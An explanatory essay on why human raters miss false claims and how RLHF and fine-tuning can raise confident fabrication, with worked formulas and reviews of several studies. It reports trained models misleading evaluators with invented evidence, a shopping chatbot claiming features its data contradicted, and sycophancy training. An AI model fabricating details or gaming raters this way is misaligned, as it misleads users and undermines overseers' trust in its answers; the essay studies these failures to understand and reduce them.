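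On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 people compared pairs of these answers and had to wait 20 seconds before they could submit a choice. GPT-4 and Claude-1 judged the pairs too. Wu and Aji also recruited 20 people with master's degrees to judge a sample of 200 pairs. The paper calls them experts, but they were not specialists in the subjects of the questions.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If one side's rating is D points above the other's, its expected score is

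1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Applying this formula to the published ratings gives the following expected scores, in percent, for a correct answer against a faulty one of the same length (about 100 words).

| Faulty answer | Crowd | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One minor error | 52 | 54 | 60 | 58 |
| Several minor errors | 58 | 69 | 83 | 69 |
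| Several major errors | 59 | 83 | 97 | 88 |

A score of 50 means the judges had no preference for the truth. When the only error was a single invented name or wrong number, neither the crowd nor the graduates scored much above 50. The graduates did far better when the errors were numerous or serious, though their figures are rough because they saw only about three pairs for each combination of versions. GPT-4 did best, but it had largely written the answers it was judging.

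Length affected the crowd's ratings more than accuracy did. The crowd gave full-length answers with several major errors 1025 points, and correct answers half as long 970. The graduates preferred the short correct answers.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the graduates' expected score for a correct answer against one with a single minor error rose from 54 to 63 percent, while the crowd's rose only from 52 to 54. The crowd also rated short answers with several major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones, at 955 and 963 points. Asking about accuracy separately helped the people who were prepared to check, but even they often missed a single invented detail.

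### Evaluators who could see the source

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments had better means of checking. In a reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, saw a passage, a question about it with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. They had three minutes, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read, so they could only skim or look for particular phrases. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

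The researchers collected evaluators' verdicts on each model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward was based on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, not on raters' preferences. Wen and colleagues designed this reward to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

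Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators approved of their answers more often. The table gives percentages before and after training. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
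| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

In the reading task, the detection rate fell from between 53 and 59 percent before training to between 30 and 35 percent after it. With the first reward, the evaluators did worse than chance after training. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer afterward (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier.

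The models also invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, their invented evidence was more convincing. One argument about academic publishing supported the wrong answer with invented economic statistics, formatted as quotations from the passage. An evaluator agreed with the argument and cited the statistics as the reason.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the model saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage. A model trained this way can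 learn to sound convincing, but it has no way of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models answered about 98 percent of questions with the same letter.

They then reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and a newer Llama model, and gave both models complete passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as the reward rose. When they kept the newer Llama model but went back to missing and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline depends on details other than the missing text.

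For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged code that is dense and hard to read. They did not rerun that experiment or repeat any of the work with human evaluators. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, because human evaluators often lack information too, but the original paper does not mention that information was limited.

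The criticism is convincing about RLHF in general. A developer would normally give the models the documents they need, and in the one case Chandna and colleagues tested, doing so made the trained model more accurate. One of Wen and colleagues' own experiments also supports the criticism. When they rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose and the wrong answers misled evaluators much less.

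The evaluators' verdicts are still informative. They had the passage in front of them and a financial incentive to be right, yet they accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. The flawed setup is also closer than the corrected one to the conditions for niche claims. A model asked about an obscure strike may have learned nothing about it, and neither the rater nor the reward model has a document to check. But unlike a chat model, which can abstain, the models in the reading task had to argue for one of two answers.

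*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of one model's answers the top rating of 5, while unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading with statements that are literally true) all became more common in one of the benchmarks. The ratings measure only how pleased evaluators were with the answers, so we can't conclude from them that evaluators looked for unverified claims and missed them.

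### Two scholars and Victorian prose

None of these experiments tested historical claims. The closest evidence from history concerns whether a person or a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true. For *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model entirely on texts from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. They then showed 20 paragraphs to two English scholars, whose fields included writing studies and nineteenth-century literature. Ten paragraphs came from the model and ten from authentic sources such as Dickens, Trollope and parliamentary reports. The scholars had to say which were which and explain their choices.

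One scholar identified all ten of the model's paragraphs, while the other accepted four of them as authentic. Both did badly on the genuine paragraphs, getting nine of 20 verdicts wrong between them. One scholar rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was a phrase from the 1990s, although Victorians used it too. The other rejected a passage by Trollope as bad writing that imitated a familiar style. Even specialists checking for anachronisms can therefore accept a model's writing as authentic or reject genuine writing.

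The scholar who was fooled four times accepted a paragraph about life in a country parish because it was so boring. The paragraph cites an agricultural treatise by a Dr. D'Arblay and quotes an MP named James Smith. Nobody had asked the scholar whether the claims were true, so he had no particular reason to check either reference, but such dull, specific details didn't make him suspicious either.

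Two people and 20 paragraphs are far too few to establish an error rate, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian did not set out to establish one. They were more interested in the scholars' reasons, which were mostly about style, something a model trained on the right texts can imitate.

### More raters, or better ones

A developer could have several people judge each answer, or hire specialists. Hosking and colleagues suggest that using trained raters, or carefully combining several raters' judgements, might solve part of the problem.

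A majority vote works well when most raters are right and their mistakes are independent. If one rater misreads a date and another clicks the wrong button, the rest outvote them. If each rater has a 60 percent chance of noticing an error, a majority of a three-person panel will notice it about 65 percent of the time, and larger panels will do better. If each rater has only a 20 percent chance, a majority of three will notice the error 10 percent of the time, and a majority of five only 6 percent. When the chance is that low, adding raters makes the panel worse, because the raters who notice the error are usually outvoted.

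This may have affected the results of Hosking and colleagues' experiment. They used the raters' most common verdict on each answer, so a single rater who found an error would not have changed the result. Some individual raters may have been better at finding errors than the 2.2 percent figure for authoritative answers suggests.

Comparisons between two answers work differently, because raters who notice nothing still have to choose. If they split evenly, a small, well-informed minority can decide the result. Suppose 10 percent of raters realise that the account of the Dock Hill strike is invented and vote for the reply stating that no such strike was found. If the other 90 percent split evenly, that reply gets 10 + 45 = 55 percent of the votes, and with enough raters it will almost always win.

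If 10 percent of raters recognise that the detailed account is invented, and 60 percent of the uninformed raters prefer it, the honest reply gets only 10 + 36 = 46 percent of the votes, and adding more raters makes it more likely to lose. With that preference, more than one rater in six would have to recognise the invention for the honest reply to win.

The evidence suggests that uninformed raters have the same tendency. They score assertive answers higher and refusals lower, and the crowd Wu and Aji recruited favoured longer answers. An invented account of a strike is likely to be longer and more assertive than an admission of ignorance.

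Raters can agree with one another and still miss errors, because they may all miss the same ones. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, raters agreed fairly well about which answers contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But in the second experiment, raters from the same website marked only about a fifth as many errors in ordinary answers as the researchers found.

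The developer could also reject an answer whenever a single rater objects. If five raters each have an independent 20 percent chance of noticing an error, at least one of them will notice it 67 percent of the time. But if each rater also independently objects to 5 percent of true answers, the panel will reject 23 percent of them. Adding raters also doesn't help if none of them can check the claim.

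Specialists detect false claims in their own fields much more often. Waddington knew immediately that Streicher had not written *Der Giftpilz*. But her expertise would be little help with an American coal strike or the wages of Gulf pearl divers, and people ask a general-purpose chat model about all of these. Specialists are also expensive. Even with graduates who were not specialists, Wu and Aji cited cost as their reason for giving them only 200 of the 5,280 pairs.

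A specialist may also reject a true answer because it is unfamiliar, as Humphries at first did with the name Rohan-Chabot. If he had been rating pairs of answers at three minutes each, he would probably have voted against the correct one.

Specialists know where to look, but looking takes time. Lancaster searched two large newspaper collections for the article about Floyd, which a rater could not do in three minutes.

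## How preference training acts on claims raters cannot check

A rater who cannot tell whether the account of the Dock Hill strike is true still has to choose between it and the other answer, and preference training uses her choice like any other. One formula converts raters' choices into rewards, and another gives the model that those rewards would eventually produce. We can use both to estimate how much training increases the false claims that raters miss, and how many false claims raters would have to catch before training reduced them.

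### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives it in this form:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

A and B are two answers to the same question, and P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers A. The rewards r(A) and r(B) are the scores that the reward model gives them, and exp(r) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If they are equal, each answer has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. If A's reward is 0.85 higher, A's chance is 70 percent, and if it is 2.2 higher, A's chance is 90 percent. The Elo formula that Wu and Aji used is the same formula on another scale, where 147 points correspond to a difference of 0.85.

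Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made. Suppose raters chose confident answers over hedged ones 70 percent of the time, and the reward model has no other way to tell the answers apart. It will then learn to score confident answers 0.85 higher. This difference is the same whether the raters recognised true statements or just liked the tone.

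### From rewards to a new model

Reinforcement learning then changes the chat model to earn more reward. If reward were the only goal, the model might end up giving whatever odd text happened to score best. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. Training tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

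The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the new model's probability divided by the starting model's, then averages these logarithms over the answers the new model gives. β (beta) is a positive number that the developer chooses. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting one, so the rewards change it less.

This problem has an exact solution, which *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) writes out. For each possible answer to a question,

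new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of "starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)" over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100 percent. Answers with a higher reward become more common, but an answer the starting model would never give still has a probability of zero.

The same solution underlies methods without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the formula so that the change in an answer's probability serves as its reward, then trains the chat model directly on raters' choices. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't remove a bias in those choices. In practice, training only approximates the exact solution and may stop well short of it.

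### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formulas. Suppose someone asks the starting model the same niche question many times. It answers confidently 60 percent of the time and hedges otherwise. One in five of the confident answers is right. Raters cannot check the answers, and they prefer a confident answer to a hedged one 70 percent of the time, whether or not it is true. The developer has set β to 0.5.

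The reward for confident answers is about 0.85 higher than for hedged ones. Dividing this by 0.5 gives about 1.69, and exp(1.69) is about 5.4, so training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by 5.4. This raises the odds from 1.5 (60 to 40) to about 8.2, or an 89 percent probability of a confident answer.

| Answer | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and true | 12 | 18 |
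| Confident and false | 48 | 71 |
| Hedged | 40 | 11 |

Training has made false answers much more common by removing most of the model's hedging, but it has not made the model more ignorant. The model still gives four false answers for every true one, because raters rewarded both equally. The starting model could also have produced any of the false answers that the trained model gives.

A test that counted only correct answers would show an improvement, from 12 to 18 percent. A developer could therefore see accuracy rise and raters satisfied while the share of false answers grew by almost half.

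The result depends heavily on β. If β were 1, the share of confident answers would rise only to 78 percent. If it were 0.1, the share would exceed 99.9 percent, and hedging would practically disappear even though raters preferred it in three of ten comparisons.

### When raters catch some falsehoods

Now suppose that raters recognise some of the false answers and prefer a hedged answer to those 90 percent of the time. When they notice nothing wrong, they still prefer the confident answer 70 percent of the time. The reward model has no information about the event either, so it gives all confident answers to the question the same score.

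When a rater catches a false answer, its chance of winning falls from 70 to 10 percent, a drop of 60 percentage points. Since 80 percent of the confident answers are false, catching a fraction d of the false ones lowers the average confident answer's chance of winning by 0.8 × 60 × d, or 48d points. Confident answers lose their advantage when that average falls 20 points, to 50 percent, so raters must catch 20 ÷ 48, or about 42 percent, of the false ones.

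| Detection rate (%) | Confident answers that beat a hedge (%) | Confident answers after training (%) | False answers after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70 | 89 | 71 |
| 20 | 60 | 78 | 62 |
| 42 | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| 60 | 41 | 42 | 34 |
| 100 | 22 | 11 | 9 |

Measured detection rates are often below the 42 percent threshold. Hosking and colleagues' raters caught about one in eleven errors in authoritative answers, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught about a third of the trained models' wrong answers. But the threshold depends on how strongly raters prefer confidence when they notice nothing wrong. If they preferred it only 55 percent of the time, a detection rate of 14 percent would be enough to remove the advantage of sounding confident.

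In this example, even if raters detect every false answer, true answers fall from 12 percent to about 2 percent, because a reward model that cannot distinguish true answers from false ones discourages both. Raters who catch falsehoods about obscure strikes can teach the model to be cautious about such strikes, but not which accounts are true.

If the reward model can recognise the errors that raters noticed, training also changes the ratio of true answers to false ones. The graduates in Wu and Aji's study preferred a correct answer to one with several major errors about 83 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, that preference would raise the accuracy of the confident answers from 20 to about 86 percent. The crowd preferred a correct answer to one with a single minor error only 52 percent of the time, which would raise accuracy to 23 percent.

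DeVilling (2025) makes the strongest form of the charge against RLHF in *The Polite Liar*. He argues that confident fabrication is a structural consequence of the method, because raters reward fluency and helpfulness, which produces a reward "where truth carries no gradient". His essay is philosophical and reports no experiments. The worked example supports him when raters catch no false claims, since the ratio of true to false claims then stays fixed. But that result depends on the detection rate rather than on RLHF itself, and truth does affect the reward when raters can recognise it.

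### How a preference for confidence can spread

Even careful raters who don't like confidence for its own sake can produce a reward model that favours it, because confident answers may be right more often on the questions raters can check.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 exam questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They used 49 sets of instructions, most of which asked the model to say how certain it was. Answers that expressed certainty, with phrases such as "I'm confident", were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for answers that expressed doubt.

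A perfect rater comparing one answer of each kind would pick the correct one, or toss a coin if both were right or both were wrong. At those accuracy rates, she would choose the confident answer about 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on her choices could learn both to recognise correct answers and to score confident wording higher. If the reward model has no information about a strike, it can't recognise correct answers about it, but it can still detect confident wording as easily as on any other question, so the wording may decide the score.

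In the worked example, a rater's 60 percent preference for confident answers would raise the share of such answers from 60 to about 78 percent, even though the rater never made a mistake. The calculation assumes that the preference carries over to the model in full, which no experiment has tested on historical claims.

A test by Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, suggests that reward models do generalise in this way. They took a standard set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers. The numbers were random, so they carried no information about quality. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher number, for both the better and the worse answers.

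Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no confidence scores of this kind. The reward models therefore probably didn't learn the preference from raters' reactions to such scores. They may have extended a preference for confident wording to the scores, or associated high numbers with quality.

When the better answer had a low number and the worse one a high number, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

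### What raters' choices show about hedging

The worked example assumes that uninformed raters prefer confidence 70 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a preference in four comparison datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. They counted expressions of certainty and doubt in the winning and losing answers.

Raters disliked hedging but had no particular liking for emphasis. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47 percent of the texts they preferred and 5.02 percent of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95 percent against 2.72 percent. Plain texts, which had neither, did best. Raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than emphatic ones.

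This helps the invented account of Dock Hill, which includes the date "in March 1893" without adding "I am certain". Readers also take plain statements as confident, so a model can sound sure just by leaving out hedges. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities with the opening words of a model's answer, and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

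The preference in the data is much weaker than the 70 percent in the example. "9 percent less often" implies that plain texts won between 52 and 55 percent of the comparisons, depending on whether the figure is a ratio or a difference in percentage points. That would raise confident answers from 60 percent to between 64 and 68 percent with β at 0.5, and to between 79 and 90 percent with β at 0.1. Even a weak preference can therefore have a strong effect if the penalty is small.

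These comparisons include summaries and general requests as well as factual questions, and the hedged texts may have been worse in other ways. Raters who cannot check a niche claim might also rely on tone more than raters generally do, but the data do not show how much more.

The reward model trained on these collections favored plain openings over hedged ones far more strongly than the raters did. Zhou and colleagues used it to score openings such as "I think it's" as responses to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged scores implies that a rater would choose the plain opening more than 99 percent of the time, but actual raters did so barely more than half the time.

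One reason may be that these openings are very unlike the long texts in the training data, where wording is only one of many qualities that matter. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a small bias in the ratings will stay small.

Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The base and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the version trained with RLHF did the opposite. This suggests that preference training caused the change. Their comparison of Llama 2 models showed the same reversal, but it combined supervised fine-tuning with RLHF, so it cannot show which of them was responsible.

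### Confidence and calibration after training

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that post-training damages calibration even when accuracy improves. It describes the report as a rare case of a developer documenting how RLHF affects calibration.

OpenAI reports that the base model and the RLHF model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so the damage did not come from a loss of knowledge. The formula for the new probabilities offers an explanation. Suppose the base model is well calibrated and gives 1893 a 60 percent chance of being the right year. If answers with that year earn a reward 0.85 higher than the alternatives, training with β at 0.5 raises the probability to 89 percent. The evidence for 1893 has not improved, but the probability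 now partly reflects what raters liked.

OpenAI also states that post-training improved GPT-4's performance on measures of factuality. This is compatible with worse calibration, because a model can give more correct answers and still provide less warning of its wrong ones, as the model in the worked example does.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have changed their methods several times since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the published reports on nine later models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases. An earlier study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same decline in the six base and chat models it compared, but it covers all of post-training, not RLHF alone.

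Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering each of a set of commonsense questions. The ratings varied before preference training but clustered near the top of the scale afterwards, whether the training used reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

However, higher stated confidence did not always make calibration worse. In Leng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank after ordinary RLHF in nine of twelve comparisons, although they write that RLHF degraded calibration. On arithmetic problems that the model worked through step by step, the gap fell from 44 to 26 percentage points as accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent. The model's stated confidence seems to have stayed close to 100 percent, so the gap shrank because the model got more answers right.

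Mistral 7B, the other model they trained, fits their description only slightly better. Its gap grew in five of six comparisons on arithmetic, science and commonsense questions, by at most 1.4 points.

Preference training probably doesn't help with niche claims as it did with arithmetic. It can improve a model's method for solving problems, but it cannot supply the name of a mine owner that neither the model nor the rater has come across. If confidence rises while accuracy stays the same, the gap between them grows.

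### A sales assistant trained to satisfy

*Machine Bullshit* describes an experiment in which a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The customer asks about one feature, such as whether a television has an OLED screen, but sees only the prices and so cannot check the answer. The chatbot has a table of features, but some entries read "not specified", so it sometimes lacks the fact the customer wants.

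The researchers compared Llama 3 8B before and after training it to satisfy customers. They set the table's entry for the cheapest product and recorded how often the chatbot claimed the product had the feature.

| Table entry for the feature | Claimed before training (%) | Claimed after training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Absent | 11.8 | 67.9 |

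When the table did not specify the feature, the trained model usually claimed it anyway. Training multiplied the odds of an unfounded claim by about 21, compared with 5.4 in the worked example. With β at 0.5, a change that large would require a preference of about 82 percent.

The last row shows that the model also made the claim in most cases where the table contradicted it, so ignorance was not the only problem. The researchers separately estimated the model's "belief" about the feature from the probabilities it gave in a multiple-choice question. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between this belief and what the model told the customer. An index near 1 means the claims are almost unrelated to the belief. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model's answers came to depend less on the facts, although the model had not become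 more confused about them.

*Machine Bullshit* attributes these changes to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the feedback came from a language model rather than people. The trained models come from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

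The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when training rewards satisfaction with claims the judge cannot check, but it is weaker evidence about people. A human rater might be more or less suspicious than the judge of a seller who says yes to everything. A shopping assistant also has an obvious reason to say yes, which an assistant answering a student's question about a strike does not have.

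### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy would also damage calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B on prompts that contained a wrong answer, using an automatic rule instead of human raters to score the responses. The model got 1 point for agreeing with the wrong answer, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to half a point for language that sounded certain.

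Sahoo then gave the trained and untrained models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, some on world history, and compared the probability each model assigned to its chosen answers with the share it got right. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points for the untrained model and 10.3 for the trained one. If training had no effect on calibration, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 38 percent of the time, so the result gives little support to the "collapse" in the paper's title.

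The experiment doesn't show that sycophantic rewards are harmless either. The range of plausible values for each model spans about five percentage points, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The training was also short. In a check before training, the model corrected the wrong answer in two of three sample prompts, and Sahoo suggests this resistance weakened the effect.

Another possible reason is that the reward acted on the wording of replies, while the test measured the probabilities of the letters A to D. A model could learn to write "certainly" more often without changing those probabilities much. The wording matters more than the probabilities to someone reading an account of the Dock Hill strike.

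### Changing the ratings

Preference training has also made some models more truthful. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In four comparisons by Leng and colleagues on the same test, ordinary RLHF raised accuracy in three, by 1 to 5 percentage points, and lowered it slightly in the fourth. Raters can easily look up such misconceptions, unlike niche claims.

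Liang and colleagues found the opposite on TruthfulQA. Their chatbot did worse after training on the simulated customers' immediate reactions, although the training involved only shopping. Both teams used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their models and prompts differed, but the contrast suggests that the feedback matters more than the algorithm.

A second experiment by Liang and colleagues tests this more directly by changing when the customer gives feedback. The simulated customer first talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the required resolution. The customer judges the conversation only after learning this outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. The researchers call this method hindsight simulation.

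Each customer's outcome was scored −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. Training on immediate feedback raised customer satisfaction but pushed this score below zero, while training with hindsight raised both. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three televisions had. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

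Training with hindsight also improved results outside shopping, on TruthfulQA and on two other tests that cover hallucination, sycophancy and privacy. In a separate study, human participants made better purchases with the hindsight-trained chatbot and were more satisfied with it.

Hindsight is harder to provide for historical claims. The shopping simulation can reveal the outcome because a table lists every television's features. There is no such table for obscure strikes, so someone would have to search for evidence of the strike before the rater judged the claim.

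Leng and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new ratings. They train the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores, so that it gives higher rewards for high confidence on answers raters preferred and for low confidence on answers they rejected. In another version, the reward for stating high confidence rises if the answer itself scores above the recent average and falls if it scores below. On commonsense questions that the model answered directly, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 5 percentage points with the second version, compared with 17 after ordinary training.

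The improvement brought the model's average confidence closer to its average accuracy, but its confidence in any one answer was still a poor guide to whether that answer was correct. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 58 percent of the time, the same as after ordinary training and not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

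Both versions also depend on the original ratings. If raters preferred the invented account of Dock Hill to an admission of ignorance, the corrected reward model would learn to favor high confidence in the invented account.

A developer could instead base the comparisons on fact-checks. A person or a program would check the claims in two answers against sources and mark the more accurate one as the winner. The rest of the training could stay the same.

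In the worked example, suppose the checks make a true confident answer beat a hedge 70 percent of the time and a false one lose to a hedge equally often. If the reward model can tell the two apart, training with β at 0.5 would cut false answers from 48 to about 8 percent and raise true ones from 12 to 57 percent. This is the best case, and it requires the reward model to have the relevant fact.

For a strike that nobody checked, the reward model can learn only that confident answers about obscure strikes usually fail when checked, so it gives them all the same lower score. False answers fall to 29 percent and true ones to 7, while hedging rises from 40 to 64 percent. The language model makes far fewer false claims, although it has not become more knowledgeable.

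Fact-checking is also biased against poorly documented events. If a checker marks an account of a strike as false because they can find no record of it, the model will learn to hedge about real events recorded only in an uncatalogued letter.

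## How demonstrations and scoring rules teach guessing or doubt

Raters' preferences are only one of the influences on a chat model during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning comes before any rater compares the model's answers. In reasoning training, a program often marks each answer right or wrong, and developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on tests marked the same way. Any of these could lead a model to supply a date for the Dock Hill strike, even if no rater had ever preferred a confident answer.

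### Example answers about facts the model has not learned

Suppose a labour historian writes an example answer about a real but obscure strike, with the correct year and the name of the mine's owner. If the base model learned nothing about this strike in pre-training, fine-tuning on the answer makes it more likely to produce both details even though it has no basis for either. The model may simply memorise the details from one such example, but from thousands it could learn a general habit of answering questions about unfamiliar strikes with a year and a name.

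In the talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) argues that example answers can teach a model to make things up or withhold information. The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrates this with a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model never learned the title in its original training, an example answer containing the title teaches it to make answers up. Training on wrong answers, by contrast, can lead the model to withhold information. The people who write the examples usually can't tell which facts the model has learned, and the problem remains when another model writes them.

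Schulman argued that imitation alone cannot prevent hallucination and that RLHF can help. It may help partly because raters judge the model's own answers, so they can mark down an invented claim if they notice it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues designed an experiment to separate learning how to answer questions from learning new facts. They asked a model each question many times, varying the sample questions in the prompt, and sorted the questions by how consistently the model answered them correctly. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it did not. According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), the model hallucinated more as the share of new facts rose. Kalai and colleagues add that fine-tuning on new information can reduce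 hallucination at first and increase it later.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They fine-tuned each model on 8,000 facts it had always recalled and 8,000 it had never recalled, such as the capital of a state or the language of a book. They then tested it on other facts it had always recalled. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 93 percent on these within one or two passes through the training data, while it was still learning the question format. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78 percent. A copy trained only on known facts finished at 96 percent.

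Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. So they measured lost knowledge, whereas Schulman was mainly concerned with questions the model could never answer.

They also tested whether a habit of answering without knowledge could explain the loss. They taught the model which countries invented places belonged to. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either kind, so a habit of answering without knowledge should have lowered accuracy equally. But after training on a million name-like places, accuracy on known facts had fallen 39 points from its peak, while with random identifiers it never fell more than 4.

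Partly random names did intermediate damage. With 10,000 places of each kind, the loss was 10.3 points for places with fully name-like names, 7.2 when one piece of each name was random, 3.8 when two pieces were, and 2.1 for pure identifiers. The loss was larger for kinds of names whose internal representations in the model more closely resembled those of real cities before training.

The explanation is that a model stores new facts in the same weights as old ones. When training makes "Greece" a more probable answer for Bergadena, it also makes "Greece" more probable for other names with a similar representation, such as Milan. To a first approximation,

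change in Milan's score for Greece = strength of the update towards Greece × overlap between Bergadena and Milan

One update rarely displaces "Italy", but the disturbances add up over many similar names. The model first loses the facts it could only just recall. Many strikes and collieries in labour history have names that share the same few words, so fine-tuning a model on thousands of obscure strikes might damage its recall of better-known ones, although nobody has tested this.

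The experiment is good evidence against Schulman's mechanism as an explanation of lost facts, but it doesn't test his main claim. Every example in every version of the training gave an answer. The tests covered only facts that the model had known, so they could not have detected whether it became more willing to answer questions about places it didn't know.

Work by Kang and colleagues (2024) bears more directly on that claim. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports their finding that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it cannot answer, it imitates the example answers it saw for other unfamiliar questions. If those examples gave confident details, so will the model. Examples that admit ignorance should then teach it to do the same, provided the developer first finds out which questions it can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues' way of sorting questions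 could identify them.

Kaplan and colleagues' two remedies help a model retain old facts but don't teach it to abstain. The first keeps a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalises later versions when their predicted probabilities move away from the copy's, similar to the penalty in preference training. This remedy reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The second remedy changes only the model's attention layers, which pass information between words. The model then learned the question format but only 1 percent of the new facts, and its accuracy on known facts stayed at 93 percent.

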